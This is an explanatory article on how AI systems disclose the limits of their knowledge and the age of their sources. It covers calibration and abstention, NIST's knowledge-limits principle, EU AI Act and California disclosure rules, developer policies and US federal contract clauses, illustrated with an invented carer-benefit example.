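# How AI systems disclose what they do not know and when their sources are out of date

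## What does it mean for an AI system to state the limits of its knowledge?

A knowledge limit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a boundary beyond which its evidence, design or testing no longer supports its answers. A chatbot whose training text ends in June reaches this limit when asked about events in July, and a program that sorts photographs of birds by species reaches it when given a photograph of an apple. Disclosing the limit means telling people, in a form they can use, that an answer falls or may fall beyond it. Laws, purchasing contracts, technical standards and developers' own rules increasingly call for this disclosure, but they differ on which limits it must cover and where it must appear.

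### Where the answers come from

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text a fragment at a time by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts a very large collection of text well, then fix the numbers and release it. What the model can reproduce about the world comes from what people had written by the time the collection stopped. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A model that answers from training alone looks nothing up, so it gives the old version of a fact that changed after the cutoff, as fluently as it states a fact that never changes. Whether a model can identify its own cutoff is a separate problem.

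The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches for documents relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model as evidence for its answer. These documents can also be out of date, because the search index may hold an old copy of a page or the page's owner may never have updated it. A stale source, meaning a genuine document whose content was once correct but no longer holds, looks much like a current one, and detecting it is hard enough to need separate treatment.

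In an invented case of what can go wrong, a country pays 80 euros a week to people who look after a disabled relative. On 6 April the government raises the rate to 84 euros, and one region, the North, adds 10 euros from its own budget. On 8 April a carer in the North asks a chatbot for the weekly rate. The right answer is 94 euros.

### Four kinds of limit

The most obvious limit here is the age of the sources. The model's training text and a government page from last year, found by the search, both give the figure as 80 euros. The page was correct when the ministry wrote it, but its validity period (the dates for which its figure applies) ended on 5 April.

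Suppose the developer built and tested the chatbot only on national benefit rules. The carer's question is then out-of-scope use, meaning use on people, places, tasks or conditions that the developer neither designed nor tested the system for. Even an up-to-date national figure would be 10 euros too low for this carer.

Evidence can also be missing or in conflict. The search may return the ministry's new page, which lists 84 euros, and a charity's leaflet, which lists 80, but nothing about the North. The question may also be incomplete, if the carer lives there but didn't mention it.

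Low confidence in the answer itself concerns the model's output more than the world or the documents. A model asked the same question ten times may answer 84 six times and 80 four times. This can happen even when the evidence is good, for instance when the source gives a monthly amount and the model must convert it to a weekly one. A more troublesome case is when the model answers 80 all ten times because nothing in its training text contradicts the old rate, even though all the other limits apply. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that an answer is current or in scope.

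### Three places to disclose a limit

In document-level disclosure, a developer states a limit in a manual or a model card, which is a short standard document on how a model was built, what it is for and where it performs badly. A standing notice is a warning in the interface that is the same for every answer. Answer-level disclosure states the limit in the answer it affects. For the carer's question, the twelve combinations might read as follows.

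| Limit | Documentation | Standing notice | The answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Training data ends in June of last year | Information may be out of date | The rate was 80 euros until 5 April; this source predates the April change |
| Scope | Tested on national benefit rules only | Covers national benefits | The North pays its own supplement, which this figure leaves out |
| Missing or conflicting evidence | Search covers ministry and charity pages, not regional ones | Check important facts with an official source | Two pages disagree, 80 and 84 euros; the one with 84 is newer |
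| Low confidence | 73% of benefit answers were right in testing | The assistant can make mistakes | 84 euros is likely, at roughly three chances in four |

The middle column is the easiest to produce and gives the least information. The same sentence appears beside a wrong benefit rate and beside the correct capital of France, so it cannot help anyone tell which answer is wrong. Documentation can be far more precise. Google (2020) argued in comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards institute, that model cards can in some cases support better decisions than explanations of single outputs. Google was writing about explanations in general, and its point is persuasive for a ministry choosing between two chatbots. But a model card would do little for the carer on 8 April, because it was written before the rate changed and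 the carer is unlikely to have opened it.

The engineers' association IEEE (2020) asked NIST for something closer to disclosure in individual answers. It said a system should be able to explain the sources and provenance of its data, and the data's limitations, relevance and reliability for the task. This is much harder than providing a model card, which requires only that the developer know a limit, because the system must detect that the limit applies while it is producing the answer. A supplier can therefore comply fully with a documentation rule even if none of the system's answers state their limits.

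### Calibration

A statement like "three chances in four" is useful only if it is roughly true. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, defines it this way: events with a stated 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. Rain forecasts are well calibrated, according to the same article, while the foreign-policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years were generally overconfident. Judging whether a source is calibrated requires a set of answers, because a single 70% forecast of rain is compatible with both rain and sunshine.

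Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 200 benefit questions, records the confidence it gives for each answer, and groups the answers by confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group:

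ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of answers in the group that are right, and confₘ is the group's average stated confidence. For the table, this comes to 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10, or ten percentage points, where a perfect score is zero.

Because ECE uses absolute values, it treats the overconfidence in the top row and the slight underconfidence in the bottom row alike, though only the overconfidence is likely to hurt anyone. A reader who sees "95%" expects one error in twenty, but one in five of those answers is wrong. A system can also have a low ECE without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. The chatbot got 146 of 200 answers right, which is 73%. If it had attached "73%" to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but no user could have told which answers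 to check.

Poor calibration is fairly common. In another comment to NIST, Tsuei (2020), then a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles and an engineer at Northrop Grumman, cited work by Chuan Guo and colleagues on image classifiers. In the modern network Tsuei described, six in ten classifications with a 90% score were correct, whereas a well-calibrated network would get nine in ten right. Guo and colleagues could correct much of this error by rescaling the scores, without retraining the network or changing its accuracy.

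### Abstention

A system can abstain instead of giving an answer with a low confidence score. Abstaining means declining to answer or replying that the answer is not known. The simplest rule is to abstain when confidence is below a set threshold.

On the same 200 questions, raising the threshold prevents more wrong answers but also withholds more correct ones. With no threshold, the chatbot gives 54 wrong answers. A threshold of 70% cuts these to 38 but withholds 24 correct answers, and a threshold of 90% cuts them to 20 but withholds 66. At 99%, the chatbot never answers, so it makes no errors but withholds all 146 correct answers. An evaluator who counted only errors would rank this system first, even though it is useless. Error rates for a system that can abstain therefore mean little without its coverage, the share of questions it answers.

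### NIST's knowledge-limits principle

NIST took up these questions in an August 2020 draft report on explainable AI, the field that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system produces. The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), proposes that an explainable system give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, that the intended audience be able to understand them, and that they correctly reflect how the system works. These three principles rest on the assumption that the system is operating where it should be. The fourth, "knowledge limits", drops that assumption and restricts when the system should operate. The principles are non-binding proposals for systems that are meant to be explainable.

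The fourth principle sets two conditions, that the system is working in circumstances its makers designed it for and that it has reached sufficient confidence in its output. The 2021 text joins them with "and", where the 2020 draft used "or".

A case can be inside or outside what a system was designed for, and the system's confidence can be high or low. Read literally, the draft's "or" allows three of these four combinations, while the final version's "and" allows only one. A chatbot tested only on national rules that confidently gives a carer in the North the national rate satisfies the draft, because it is confident, but fails the final version. Tsuei had asked for this change, above all for safety-critical systems. Tsuei argued that machine learning assumes the cases a system meets in use resemble those in its training data. A system may happen to do well on other cases, but using it for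 them calls for extra testing, as it does when an aircraft builder uses an off-the-shelf part in a way its maker did not intend.

It is hard to tell whether NIST changed its mind or corrected a slip. *Can AI Explain Itself* (2020), a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley, quoted the wording with "or" but explained that a system with insufficient confidence should not supply a decision, which follows only from "and". NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than fifty submissions, and Phillips and colleagues thank the people who sent them as a group.

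The final report also keeps an ambiguity that Hadjimichael (2020) noticed in the draft, in *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*. The draft required a system to recognise and enforce its limits in one place, but only to express them in another. A system that enforces its limits gives no answer beyond them, while one that only expresses them can still answer with a warning. In the final report, the definition restricts operation, but the conclusion asks that a system express its limits.

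The report gives two examples, both involving a classifier of bird species. In one, someone shows it an apple, which is outside its domain. In the other, the bird in the image is too blurred for the classifier to identify with enough confidence. Boggs (2020), of the contractor Leidos, objected that the blurred bird illustrates missing information in the picture. In Boggs's terms, a sharp photograph of a species absent from the training data would show a true limit of knowledge. The distinction matters in practice because a better photograph would not help the classifier identify a species it was never trained on. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, complained that the draft cited no literature for its division between out-of-domain inputs and low confidence, and the final section cites none either.

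Neither example involves time. Suppose a carer who lives outside the North, and so gets no supplement, asks for the weekly rate on 8 April. The question is within the domain of a chatbot tested on national benefit rules, but the model may answer 80 euros with high confidence when the right answer is 84. The wrong answer passes the stricter test of 2021 unless "designed conditions" include a range of dates. Haga and Vickers came close to addressing this problem when they suggested that an explanation should cover how often someone updates the data.

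"Designed conditions" is a clearer idea for a bird classifier, which has a fixed list of species, than for a chatbot that accepts almost any question. Omaar and Castro (2020), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that developers cannot foresee every use, and that only the operator who deploys a system can verify that it is working as designed. Their argument is at least partly right for the carer's chatbot. The agency running the service knows that it has users in the North, but it relies on the developer to tell it that nobody tested the system on Northern rules.

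### The objection that an uncertain answer can beat silence

Several commenters doubted that low confidence should stop a system from answering. Hyatt (2020), who made the fullest case, gave the example of a system that finds a 50% chance of one outcome, 25% of a second and 5% for each of several others. Someone assessing a risk can use those figures, and people take calculated risks on imperfect knowledge all the time. Hyatt argued that an uncertain partial prediction can be more useful than none if the stated uncertainty is a good estimate of the true one.

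Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one is worth −c, and no answer is worth 0. Acting on an answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c, which is positive when p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the answer is worth acting on when p is above 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, p must be above 90%. The carer who wants a rough idea of next month's budget and the carer about to sign a lease have different values of c, and the chatbot usually has neither value. A calibrated probability lets each carer apply their own c, whereas a fixed threshold imposes the same c on both.

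Hyatt's proposed wording kept the design condition as an absolute requirement and loosened only the confidence condition. The system would have to either be sufficiently confident or produce a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty that itself meets the four principles. For the blurred bird, such an estimate would list the species it might be, with probabilities, and those it cannot be. Phillips and colleagues did not adopt this alternative. Their sample reply to the blurred picture, that there is a bird but the image is too poor to identify it, partly follows the same approach because it tells the user what the system could establish.

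Hadjimichael asked whether the principle was needed, arguing that a classifier trained only on birds has no category for "not a bird" and so cannot comply. A classifier built to handle more than birds will give every species a low score when shown something else, and users can already take that score as a warning. The first point is a real difficulty. The second depends on the scores being reliable, and the networks in Tsuei's comment were right only six times in ten at a score of 90%. In *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021), the Future of Life Institute called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles and held that a probability alone should not satisfy it. The institute pointed out that an ordinary classifier treats its training classes as the only possibilities, so a bird classifier shown an apple will divide its probability among birds.

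How useful a confidence figure is also depends on who receives it. PwC (2020) imagined a passenger whose self-driving car announces that it is 65% sure it sees a pedestrian. The passenger can do nothing with that figure, and PwC suggested a prompt to take the wheel because conditions have worsened. The carer has time to telephone the benefits office, but even there "84 euros, not counting any Northern supplement" is probably more useful than a percentage, because the carer would then know what to ask.

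NIST did not specify how to measure compliance, so a buyer who wanted to hold a supplier to the fourth principle would have had to devise a test. When the draft came out, Phillips said in NIST's announcement that the right benchmarks for explainability were not yet known. A year later, Phillips and colleagues reviewed ways to evaluate whether explanations are understandable and accurate, but left out knowledge limits because they knew of little work on the subject. For comparison, they looked at people, who tend to misjudge their own ability relative to others but can gauge their confidence in a particular decision better than chance.

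## What do general AI laws, technical standards and developers' own rules require?

NIST's four principles are voluntary. The European Union and California have since adopted cross-industry rules that require some disclosure of knowledge limits, though mostly in documents that chatbot users are unlikely to read. US federal contract terms and health regulators add their own requirements, and product liability law gives suppliers another reason to state limits.

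The EU's AI Act has two relevant parts, which follow different timetables. One covers "high-risk" systems, and the other covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which companies build into many products. A chatbot can contain a general-purpose model without being high-risk itself.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone high-risk systems are used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Other high-risk systems form part of products that EU safety law already regulates. A system that decides whether a carer qualifies for a benefit would probably count as high-risk, but a chatbot that only tells carers the weekly rate probably would not, so the duties below probably would not apply to it.

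The main disclosure duty is in Article 13 of the Act (European Commission online edition, *Article 13*, wording as of 27 July 2026). It requires a provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the benefits example, the carer is neither of these, since the provider is a software company and the deployer is the benefits agency.

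The instructions must cover the system's "capabilities and limitations of performance". The provider must give the level of accuracy it tested for and the deployer can expect, with the metrics, and describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level. A figure such as 73% of benefit answers right would partly meet the accuracy requirement. The requirement to describe circumstances could cover the age of the data. If benefit rates change every April, a drop in accuracy every April is foreseeable, and a careful provider would warn the agency about it. However, this is an interpretation of a general phrase, and Article 13 mentions neither a knowledge cutoff nor the date of any source.

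The clause on misuse is narrower, covering only circumstances, in intended use or in "reasonably foreseeable misuse", that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It is easy to foresee that carers in the North will use a chatbot tested only on national rules. It is much less clear that an answer 10 euros too low endangers a fundamental right, so a provider might reasonably leave this circumstance out. Any requirement to disclose it would then have to come from the accuracy clause.

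Two further items apply only "when appropriate": performance for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the data used for training and testing. A knowledge cutoff would fit under the second, but a provider could argue from the wording that it isn't needed.

The clause that deals most directly with time requires the provider to state the system's expected lifetime and any necessary maintenance, including how often it is due and what software updates it involves. Refreshing the index that a chatbot searches arguably counts as maintenance. If it does, the provider would at least have to tell the agency how often to do it. Haga and Vickers had asked NIST for something similar.

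All of this information appears in documents written for a professional buyer. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* reproduces the Act's explanation that the purpose is to help deployers understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. Article 13 does not require the agency to pass any of this information on to the carer. Article 50 separately requires a notice to users, but the notice only has to tell them that they are dealing with an AI system.

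As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet require any provider to disclose anything. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products.

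### What model developers must give to the companies that build on them

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply earlier, on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires a developer to document its model for regulators and for "downstream" companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The documentation for downstream companies must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

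Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its transparency chapter contains a standard form, the *Model Documentation Form*, that shows who receives each item. Developers must give downstream companies the items meant for them without being asked, while regulators receive theirs only on request and must keep them confidential.

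The form has no field for a knowledge cutoff or the date the developer last collected data. It has fields for other dates, including the model's first release, its EU release and the form's last update. It also covers training time, computation and energy use. A developer could complete every field without revealing the year in which the training data ends.

The form also has no field for limitations, which is odd given what Article 53 requires. The closest items cover scope. Developers must describe either intended or restricted uses, and list either the kinds of system the model suits or the kinds it doesn't. A developer can therefore list "customer support" as an intended use without naming any use the model is unsuitable for. The form does have an item for the subject areas, regions and languages that the training data covers. This would help a company judge whether the model is likely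 to know much about the North's benefit rules, but only regulators receive it.

Under the Code, developers also commit to keeping the documentation up to date, according to the summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the documentation need not disclose how up to date the model itself is.

### The EU's public summary of training data

Article 53 separately requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Under the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the developer must give the month and year in which it last collected or obtained training data, and indicate whether the model continues to train on new data after that. For web pages that its own software collected (known as crawling), the developer must also give the first and last months of collection.

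The general section of an earlier draft instead had a field for the "knowledge cutoff date", according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template*. A collection date is easier to establish from a developer's records, which may be why the Commission preferred it, but it is less useful for judging an answer.

If a developer stopped collecting web pages on 30 April, just over three weeks after the government raised the carer's rate from 80 to 84 euros, the summary would correctly give April as the latest collection date. But the model would have trained on years of pages with the old rate and perhaps a handful with the new one, so it might well answer 80. The date in the summary is the latest the model's knowledge could reach, and its effective knowledge of a subject may end well before then.

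The template widens the gap because it covers every stage of training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on material such as example conversations and people's ratings of its answers. They may gather this material months after the last web crawl, and it counts towards the latest collection date even if it contains little news about the world.

Three summaries from leading developers show what this produces in practice.

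| Model | EU release | Date of summary | Latest collection date given | Period of web crawling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | August 2025 | About 2018 to August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | July 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 6 August 2026 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists May as the end of the crawl and August as the latest collection date. A reader who took August as the cutoff could be off by two or three months, and the error could be larger because there are few pages about recent events.

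OpenAI's summary is vague about dates, describing datasets from varying periods, "with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Read literally, this sets no limit on when the rest was collected, though OpenAI presumably means that it collected none of the data after that date. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) is slightly clearer, with "some data" collected up to July 2026, but it doesn't specify how much. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, singles out this phrase as an example of language that creates the impression of information. Its main concern is with copyright holders, who need to know whether a developer used their work, but the criticism applies equally to someone who wants to know how old a model's knowledge is.

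The lab also complained that most developers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source without identifying the version. The archive comes out in dated versions, so an outsider who knew which one was used could look up the pages in it. In the benefits example, a researcher could check whether it included the ministry's new page.

Summaries have also been late. Developers must publish the summary by the day they release the model in the EU. The only exception is for models released before 2 August 2025, which have until 2 August 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated more than seven months later. That was three days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In March 2026, *How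 Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from the leading developers, although some small open-source teams had already published good ones.

Enforcement seems to have changed that. The Dublin lab found 39 summaries in early August, and its running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80, with another 46 models apparently lacking one. The lab grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, received an A and an A+, so a much fuller summary is evidently possible. The grades cover the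 whole summary, so they are weak evidence of how well it reports dates.

A summary can also go out of date. The Commission requires an update every six months if the developer has trained the model on further data that changes the summary's content, or sooner if the change is significant. OpenAI applies its GPT-6 Astra summary to all later releases in the model's life, so a reader in 2027 will need to check whether the August date is still correct.

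### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that make a generative AI system for public use or materially change one by retraining or fine-tuning it, so a small firm that adapts another company's model may have to comply. Covered companies must publish a "high-level summary" of the training data for systems released since January 2022. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the twelve items the summary must contain. Several concern ownership, copyright and personal information, and items 10 and 11 concern dates.

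Item 10 is the period when the developer collected the data, with a notice if collection is continuing. Item 11 is the date the developer first used each dataset. This date is of little help in judging how current an answer is, since a dataset first used in 2021 may have had yearly additions since. An earlier version of the bill, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)*, would have required the dates of first and last use. The date of last use would have been more helpful, because a model cannot have learnt anything from a dataset after its developer stopped using it.

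OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states in two sentences that the company began collecting data in about 2018, is still collecting it, and first used its datasets in 2021. The same dates cover every OpenAI system, although the newest data in GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is about a year apart, according to the company's EU summaries. The EU summary for GPT-6 Astra also gives an earlier start date, with web crawling beginning in about March 2013. That is five years before the start date in the Californian summary and more than two years before OpenAI existed. The 2013 date may reflect older material that OpenAI obtained later, but neither document explains the difference.

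Anthropic's California disclosure, quoted in Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, refers readers to each model's system card, a long report that developers publish alongside a release, for the period in which Anthropic collected public information. It describes the collection of data from other sources as ongoing. Johnston checked the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest public model, and found no collection period and no dates of first use. Johnston concluded that the disclosure fell short of the law's minimum requirements, but acknowledged that it was on many measures the most detailed from any large developer. No court has ruled on whether Anthropic's disclosure meets those requirements, and the statute does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs.

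Yet Anthropic was able to give dates in its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, which lists a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026. The difference is probably due to the format each law requires. The EU template has a month-and-year field for each model, so a missing answer is obvious. California lets developers write a general description in their own format, and a notice that collection is ongoing partly satisfies item 10 but leaves out the only date that would help a user. A fixed field for each model looks like the better design for such rules, although developers have given vague answers in the EU's fields too.

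California's AB 2013 may not survive in its present form. The developer xAI has sued the state's attorney general, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* warns that a victory on the First Amendment argument would become a model for challenges to other state laws on AI transparency. Any future state rule requiring chatbots to tell users their limits would presumably face the same challenge.

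### Standards that are still on the way

The AI Act sets out duties in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. For Article 13, a standard could settle whether "foreseeable circumstances" include the age of the data, and how a provider should report that age.

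Those standards were not ready as the original deadline approached. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that postponing the high-risk duties will give the standards committee time to publish them. Until they are published, a provider preparing for December 2027 has to work from the text of the article.

Existing international standards do not carry that presumption by themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the two main international standards bodies, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify organisations against it. Its guidance on information for users includes a system's limitations and expected lifetime, and its guidance on data records includes the date of the last update. ISO/IEC 12792, from 2025, classifies the information that different groups may need about an AI system, to help them ask for it in the same terms.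 Both standards are voluntary. A company could follow them with a good manual and a well-kept data register, and its chatbot could still give the carer last year's rate without a date.

### What developers tell their own models to do

The large developers also write their own rules for how their models should behave in conversation. Unlike everything above, these rules apply to the answer itself. Each developer can change its rules at any time.

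OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, the model should express uncertainty when a question goes beyond its knowledge or when the uncertainty should affect what the user does. One listed reason for uncertainty is that information may have changed over time. The 2025 versions also rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

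The ranking is sensible, but it does not specify how much better one outcome is than the next. The model has to choose whether to answer without knowing if its answer is right. As with the carer's budget and lease, whether a hedged answer is better than no answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. The ranking is therefore compatible both with a model that answers nearly everything and with one that often declines.

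Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and compares good conduct to that of a professional who knows the limits of their expertise. This instruction is more general than OpenAI's. A model could follow it fully and still give the carer the old rate if it had no reason to doubt the figure.

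Developers can address particular gaps more directly in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts. Willison, a software developer, quoted part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 on a blog. The passage describes export controls and a suspension of access to some of Anthropic's own models, which happened after Claude's knowledge cutoff. It explains that Claude knows of these events only from this notice and instructs Claude to confirm them if anyone asks. It adds that the situation may have changed since, so Claude should look for newer information when it can search and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website.

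This notice is good practice for a single topic. It gives the model an account of what happened, makes clear that the information has a date, and provides somewhere to send the user. But it works only because someone at Anthropic knew about the event, expected questions and wrote the notice by hand. Nobody will do that for every benefit rate in every country. The notice will also go out of date unless someone revises it, although its last instruction partly allows for that.

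### The age of the source behind one answer

Suppose the carer's chatbot searches the web on 8 April, finds last year's ministry page and answers 80 euros. None of these instruments expressly requires the answer to include the page's date.

In its explanatory notice, the European Commission reasons that Article 53 refers to "training", so developers need not include documents that a model retrieves in the EU's public summary unless the model also learns from them. The Commission concedes in a footnote that such documents may significantly influence the output, and lets developers describe them voluntarily. AB 2013 also leaves them out because it covers only data used for training. This exclusion matters more as chatbots rely more on search, because a training date is then a weaker guide to how old the information in an answer is.

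Article 13 offers a better argument for requiring systems to show a source's date. Besides instructions for use, it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A benefits officer who sees "80 euros" cannot judge the figure without knowing whether the source predates the April change, so one could argue that the system must show the date. A provider could reply that a warning in the manual and a link to the page are enough. The article supports either reading, and even under the first, the system would have to show the date to the benefits officer but not necessarily to the carer.

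OpenAI's Model Spec does apply to the carer's answer in principle, because it treats information that may have changed as grounds for uncertainty. But users cannot enforce it, and it depends on the model detecting that the page is old. A rule could avoid much of that difficulty by requiring the system to show the source's date and any stated validity period next to each figure it retrieves. Software can often copy these from the page without the model having to assess whether the figure is still correct.

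| Instrument | Who discloses to whom | Documentation | Standing notice | Individual answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Accuracy, circumstances affecting it, risks from misuse, maintenance | None | Output must be interpretable; no mention of source dates | From 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (in products) |
| Code of Practice form | Model developer to downstream companies, and to regulators on request | Intended or restricted uses; no cutoff or collection date | None | None | Voluntary; underlying duty since 2 August 2025 |
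| EU training-data summary | Model developer to the public | Latest collection date and crawling period | None | None; retrieved documents excluded | Since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| California AB 2013 | Developer to the public | Collection period and dates of first use | None | None | Since 1 January 2026; under challenge in court |
| European harmonised standards | Provider to deployer | Expected to give detail on Article 13 | Not settled | Not settled | In preparation |
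| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation to users | Limitations and expected lifetime | None specified | None specified | Voluntary, since 2023 |
| OpenAI Model Spec | Model to user | None | None | Uncertainty, including about information that may have changed | Company policy |
| Anthropic constitution | Model to user | None | None | Calibrated confidence | Company policy |

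## How did "acknowledge uncertainty" become a US contract term?

The EU and Californian rules mainly require documents, but US federal purchasing policy began by setting requirements for models' answers. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. One is ideological neutrality. The other, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

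This sentence covers missing or conflicting evidence, one of the four kinds of limit. If a US agency ran the carer's chatbot, an answer should therefore mention that two pages disagree about the rate, or that the search found nothing about the North.

An out-of-date source is a harder case. If the search returns only last year's ministry page, the model has one official source and nothing that contradicts it, so it can answer 80 euros without a caveat and arguably still comply with this sentence. Counting everything published anywhere as "reliable information" doesn't help, because the ministry's new page then gives the current figure and leaves no uncertainty to acknowledge. The wrong figure may breach the order's separate requirement to be truthful, but the carer still gets no warning.

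An executive order instructs agencies and does not bind suppliers directly, so the sentence could apply to a supplier only through a contract. Its wording changed considerably between the order and the contract.

### The budget office's instructions

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, had to tell agencies how to apply the order. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to include terms on both principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. He also told them to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and to do so before using any option to extend them.

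Agencies must ask every supplier for four things: an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, user resources such as tutorials, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A supplier could provide all four without explaining how its model handles incomplete information.

Uncertainty comes up again only in a longer list of items that an agency may request if its planned use calls for them. The list includes the system prompt, especially any instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete, conflicting or open to interpretation. It also includes benchmark scores that compare ambiguous with straightforward questions, and features that make a model cite its sources. The system prompt would show whether anyone had told the model to mention conflicting sources, but the benchmark scores would be better evidence of whether it does. An agency that asks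 only for the minimum may receive neither. Vought noted that models serving the public, which would include the carer's chatbot, may need extra documentation, but left the decision to each agency.

The memo also tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to a supplier's eligibility and payment. The label is meant to support termination for default if the supplier refuses to correct a breach.

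The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although the memo encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. Agencies may also skip them for models they obtain under a free open-source licence, if they make their own checks. The memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB decides otherwise.

### How the Energy Department turned answers into documents

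The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter of 8 May to the department's contracting officers, with the same title as the OMB memo. Its definition of truth-seeking is close to the executive order's and includes "acknowledging uncertainty". But the attached contract clause, which suppliers sign, instead defines a truth-seeking system as one "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations".

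If the chatbot finds two conflicting pages and gives the carer a single confident figure, the agency could call that answer a failure under the order's wording. Under the clause, the supplier could reply that its manual lists conflicting sources as a known weakness. The letter does not explain the change, but it was probably attractive partly because a contracting officer can check a manual by reading it and would have to run a test to check answers.

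The clause requires a supplier to record "known limitations and failure modes" in those documents, including subjects on which outputs are less reliable, and to give end users clear guidance and warnings about them. This goes further than Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires instructions only for the organisation deploying the system. However, a standing notice could probably satisfy the clause, and it covers only "known" limitations, which favours suppliers that do little testing. If nobody tested the chatbot on the North's rules, for example, the supplier may not know that it gets them wrong.

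When the government reports repeated inaccurate or misleading outputs, the supplier must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense, and the clause lists "updated documentation" as one possible measure. A supplier whose chatbot kept giving last year's rates could therefore offer to add a sentence to the manual. The department might reasonably reject that as inadequate, but the supplier could argue that the clause allows it.

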